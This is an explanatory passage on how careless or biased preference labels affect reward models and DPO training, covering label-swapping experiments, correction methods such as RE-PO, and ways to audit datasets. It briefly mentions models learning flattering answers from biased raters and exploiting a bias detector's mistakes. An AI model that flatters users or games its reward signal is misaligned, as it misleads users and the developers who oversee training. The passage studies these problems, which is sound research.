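Labels from both paid annotators and users can be careless or biased. Crowdworkers, like users, favour flattering answers, and many users presumably click without reading. The table's invented examples assume that careful judges prefer a correct answer to a more pleasing one 60% of the time. In each group, some people always choose the pleasing answer, and the rest are as attentive as the table shows.

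| Group | Attentiveness | Always choose the pleasing answer | Correct answer's share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless annotators with no shared bias | 0.5 | 0% | 55% |
| Careless annotators, a few of them biased | 0.5 | 10% | 49.5% |
| Careful users, a few of them biased | 1 | 5% | 57% |
| Careful users, many of them biased | 1 | 20% | 48% |

Either group can provide the better labels, depending on how common the bias is. When the other raters are careless, fewer biased raters are needed to reverse the result. If the others are fully careful, more than 17% of raters must be biased to reverse it, but if their attentiveness is 0.5, just over 9% is enough. Clear preferences are harder to reverse. If 90% of careful judges preferred the correct answer and everyone else was careful, 44% of raters would have to be biased.

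### Experiments with deliberate errors

Researchers can measure the effect of labelling errors by corrupting a known share of the labels and training a model on the result. In an early study, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters (adjustable numbers), to summarise Reddit posts and hold conversations. They used a larger model's scores as the standard of correctness.

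Researchers added three kinds of error to 5% to 50% of labels: choices reversed at random, mistakes mainly on close comparisons, and random errors in the answers' scores. All three did similar harm. Up to 30% errors, each additional ten percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate against its original version by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model with 45% errors but made it worse with 50%.

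The attentiveness formula helps explain why the damage grows faster as the error rate rises. Going from 10% to 20% errors lowers attentiveness from 0.8 to 0.6, which removes a quarter of the remaining signal, while going from 40% to 50% removes all of it.

Real datasets are harder to place on this curve. Gao and colleagues put the share of noisy labels at 20–40%, based partly on a dataset in which 19–37% of crowdworkers' preferences were noisy when judged against a standard such as experts' choices. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also reports noisy labels in common preference datasets, whatever the source of the labels. But such estimates can count honest disagreement as error.

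Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on Anthropic's public set of about 160,000 comparisons, with up to 50% of the labels swapped. In DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters, the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were swapped. In Gemma 2, which has 2 billion, it halved at about 33%. The attentiveness formula predicts 25% for mild preferences. Gemma 2's gap may have shrunk more slowly because the model is larger, but the two models also have different designs.

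The damage barely showed in the reward models' accuracy, which fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped. Wu also had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The model trained with half its labels swapped chose no better than chance, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. But the scores it gave its chosen answers kept rising as it had more to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

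Random errors also strengthened the reward model's bias towards longer answers. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. One explanation is that the model relies more on simple patterns, such as length, when the labels contain less information about quality.

Wu also found that swapping the labels on the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that mistakes on close comparisons did no more harm than other mistakes, but their method made such mistakes more likely, whereas Wu reversed every label in the chosen group. A complete reversal gives the model a consistent wrong pattern to learn, so it may act more like a shared bias.

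Annotators are unlikely to catch many of these errors by reviewing their own work. In another experiment, Wu had 50 people choose between answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and people pointed out the swap only 9% of the time. They couldn't see both answers on that page, and some may have noticed the swap without saying so. Even so, asking annotators for reasons could produce convincing explanations for wrong labels.

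### Training methods that allow for unreliable labels

If a developer knows how many labels are randomly reversed, it can correct for them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on recorded choices without a separate reward model. It does this by reducing the loss, a number that is high when the model considers the recorded choice unlikely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version that corrects for a share ε of reversed labels:

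corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2ε)

If ε, the share of reversed labels, is 0.2, each label counts 1.33 times for the recorded choice and −0.33 times for the opposite one. Since 80% of the labels are right and 20% are reversed, the true choice counts once on average (0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33) and the opposite choice counts zero times. At ε = 0.5, the labels contain no information, and the weights are undefined because their denominator, 1 − 2ε, is zero.

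This correction makes a shared bias worse. In the example where the correct answer won 42% of choices, a developer who assumed that 20% of labels were randomly reversed would conclude that only 37% of careful people preferred it. The correction also assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates the chance of a reversal from the content of each comparison.

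#### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how often each annotator is right while they train the model. Their measure of reliability, r, is the chance that a label is correct. Coin flips therefore have a reliability of 0.5, and attentiveness equals 2r − 1. If the model being trained gives the recorded choice a probability m, the probability that the label is correct is

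w = m·r / (m·r + (1 − m)(1 − r))

One method for handling labelling errors estimates the probability, w, that an annotator's recorded choice is correct. For an annotator with a reliability of 0.9, w is 0.95 when the model gives the recorded choice a 70% chance, 0.5 when that chance is 10%, and 0.16 when it is 2%. Training weights the recorded choice by w and the opposite choice by 1 − w, so when the model gives the recorded choice a very low chance, it learns mainly the opposite. The method also moves its estimate of the annotator's reliability towards the average w of their labels, then repeats the process.

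Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on MultiPref, whose training data identifies 227 annotators. They trained each of two models with and without RE-PO and compared the results on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge chooses between each model's answers and a set of reference answers. The table gives win rates adjusted for answer length.

| Model | AI judge | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Standard | 28.8% | 31.8% |
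| Mistral 7B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.2% | 32.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Standard | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.3% | 40.4% |

RE-PO raised both models' scores by about three to four points, whichever judge was used. It estimated that most annotators were highly reliable and that a smaller group was much less reliable.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from telling annotators apart. Mistral gained 7 points on another dataset, where RE-PO treated all labels as coming from one annotator, and the MultiPref test did not include a single-annotator version for comparison. The reliability estimates also depend partly on the initial value the researchers chose. When two answers are equally likely under the model, w equals r, so the label provides no evidence about the annotator. If many comparisons are close, an estimate that starts high will tend to stay high.

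In a separate test, Cao and colleagues treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth and added random errors to copies of a dataset. RE-PO's reliability estimates closely followed the real values, but the method is designed to find this kind of error.

#### Errors that these methods miss

RE-PO can't detect a mistake that most annotators share. Their labels might train the model to give a pleasing but wrong answer an 80% chance of being preferred. If every annotator starts with a reliability of 0.9, a label favouring that answer then gets a w (the estimated probability that the label is correct) of 0.97, while a label favouring the correct answer gets 0.69. Over many such comparisons, RE-PO would raise its reliability estimates for the biased annotators and lower them for the others.

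The same could happen to an honest minority with different tastes, because the method assumes that every comparison has one true preference. Annotators who secretly use a chatbot might look especially reliable if its preferences resemble those of the model in training. A strategic user who lies about only a few topics could keep a high rating. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that RE-PO may also fail if the starting model is badly misaligned, since it would then treat the wrong labels as reliable.

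Gao and colleagues filtered out comparisons without a clear difference in quality. This helped when errors were concentrated among close comparisons, but not when labels were reversed at random, because random errors are just as common among clear comparisons.

Kaufmann and colleagues propose using response times to estimate how strongly people prefer an answer, on the theory that people choose faster when the difference is clear. Their method compares each person's times only with that person's other times, because some people are always slower. In simulations, it needed 61–83% as much data to match ordinary training. It might work less well with real annotators, because a careless click is also fast and could be mistaken for a strong preference.

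Correcting a shared bias requires information from outside the labels. Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. To do this, the developer must know to look for this bias and have a reliable detector for such agreement. The model may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Implications for frontier models

Developers keep most of the preference data for frontier models private, so outsiders can't tell which errors it contains. In the experiments that added errors to labels, the largest model trained on those labels had 2 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to much larger models. But using a larger model won't by itself remove a bias that labellers share, because a model that fits their labels more accurately also learns more of the bias.

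The number of labels or annotators is weak evidence of quality. High accuracy on held-out labels is not much better, because labels from the same pool can contain the same bias. Large errors can also go unnoticed in public data. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Fixing the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found it by manual inspection months after the dataset's release.

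Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that preference datasets available for analysis usually contain the prompts, answers and choices, but often lack reliable annotator identities. The datasets also rarely record how long an annotator had been working or what they had labelled before. Without identities, researchers can't estimate how reliable each annotator is or tell whether one supplier's team judges differently from another's.

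Developers could check for random errors by repeating comparisons, and for shared bias by having people from outside the usual pool carefully fact-check and judge a sample. Wu found that statistical tests could detect swapped labels even when only 10% were swapped, but the tests required training several models or having a clean reference model. A frontier developer could probably afford this. Outsiders would learn more from the published results of these checks than from the size of the dataset, even if the answers themselves stayed private.

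The risk also depends on how much training relies on preferences. Where a program can check a calculation or run code, a biased label matters less because the developer has another source of evidence. For tone, personal advice or whether to challenge a user's beliefs, the main evidence may be human preferences and the AI judges trained on them. A shared taste for pleasing answers is hardest to detect in these areas.
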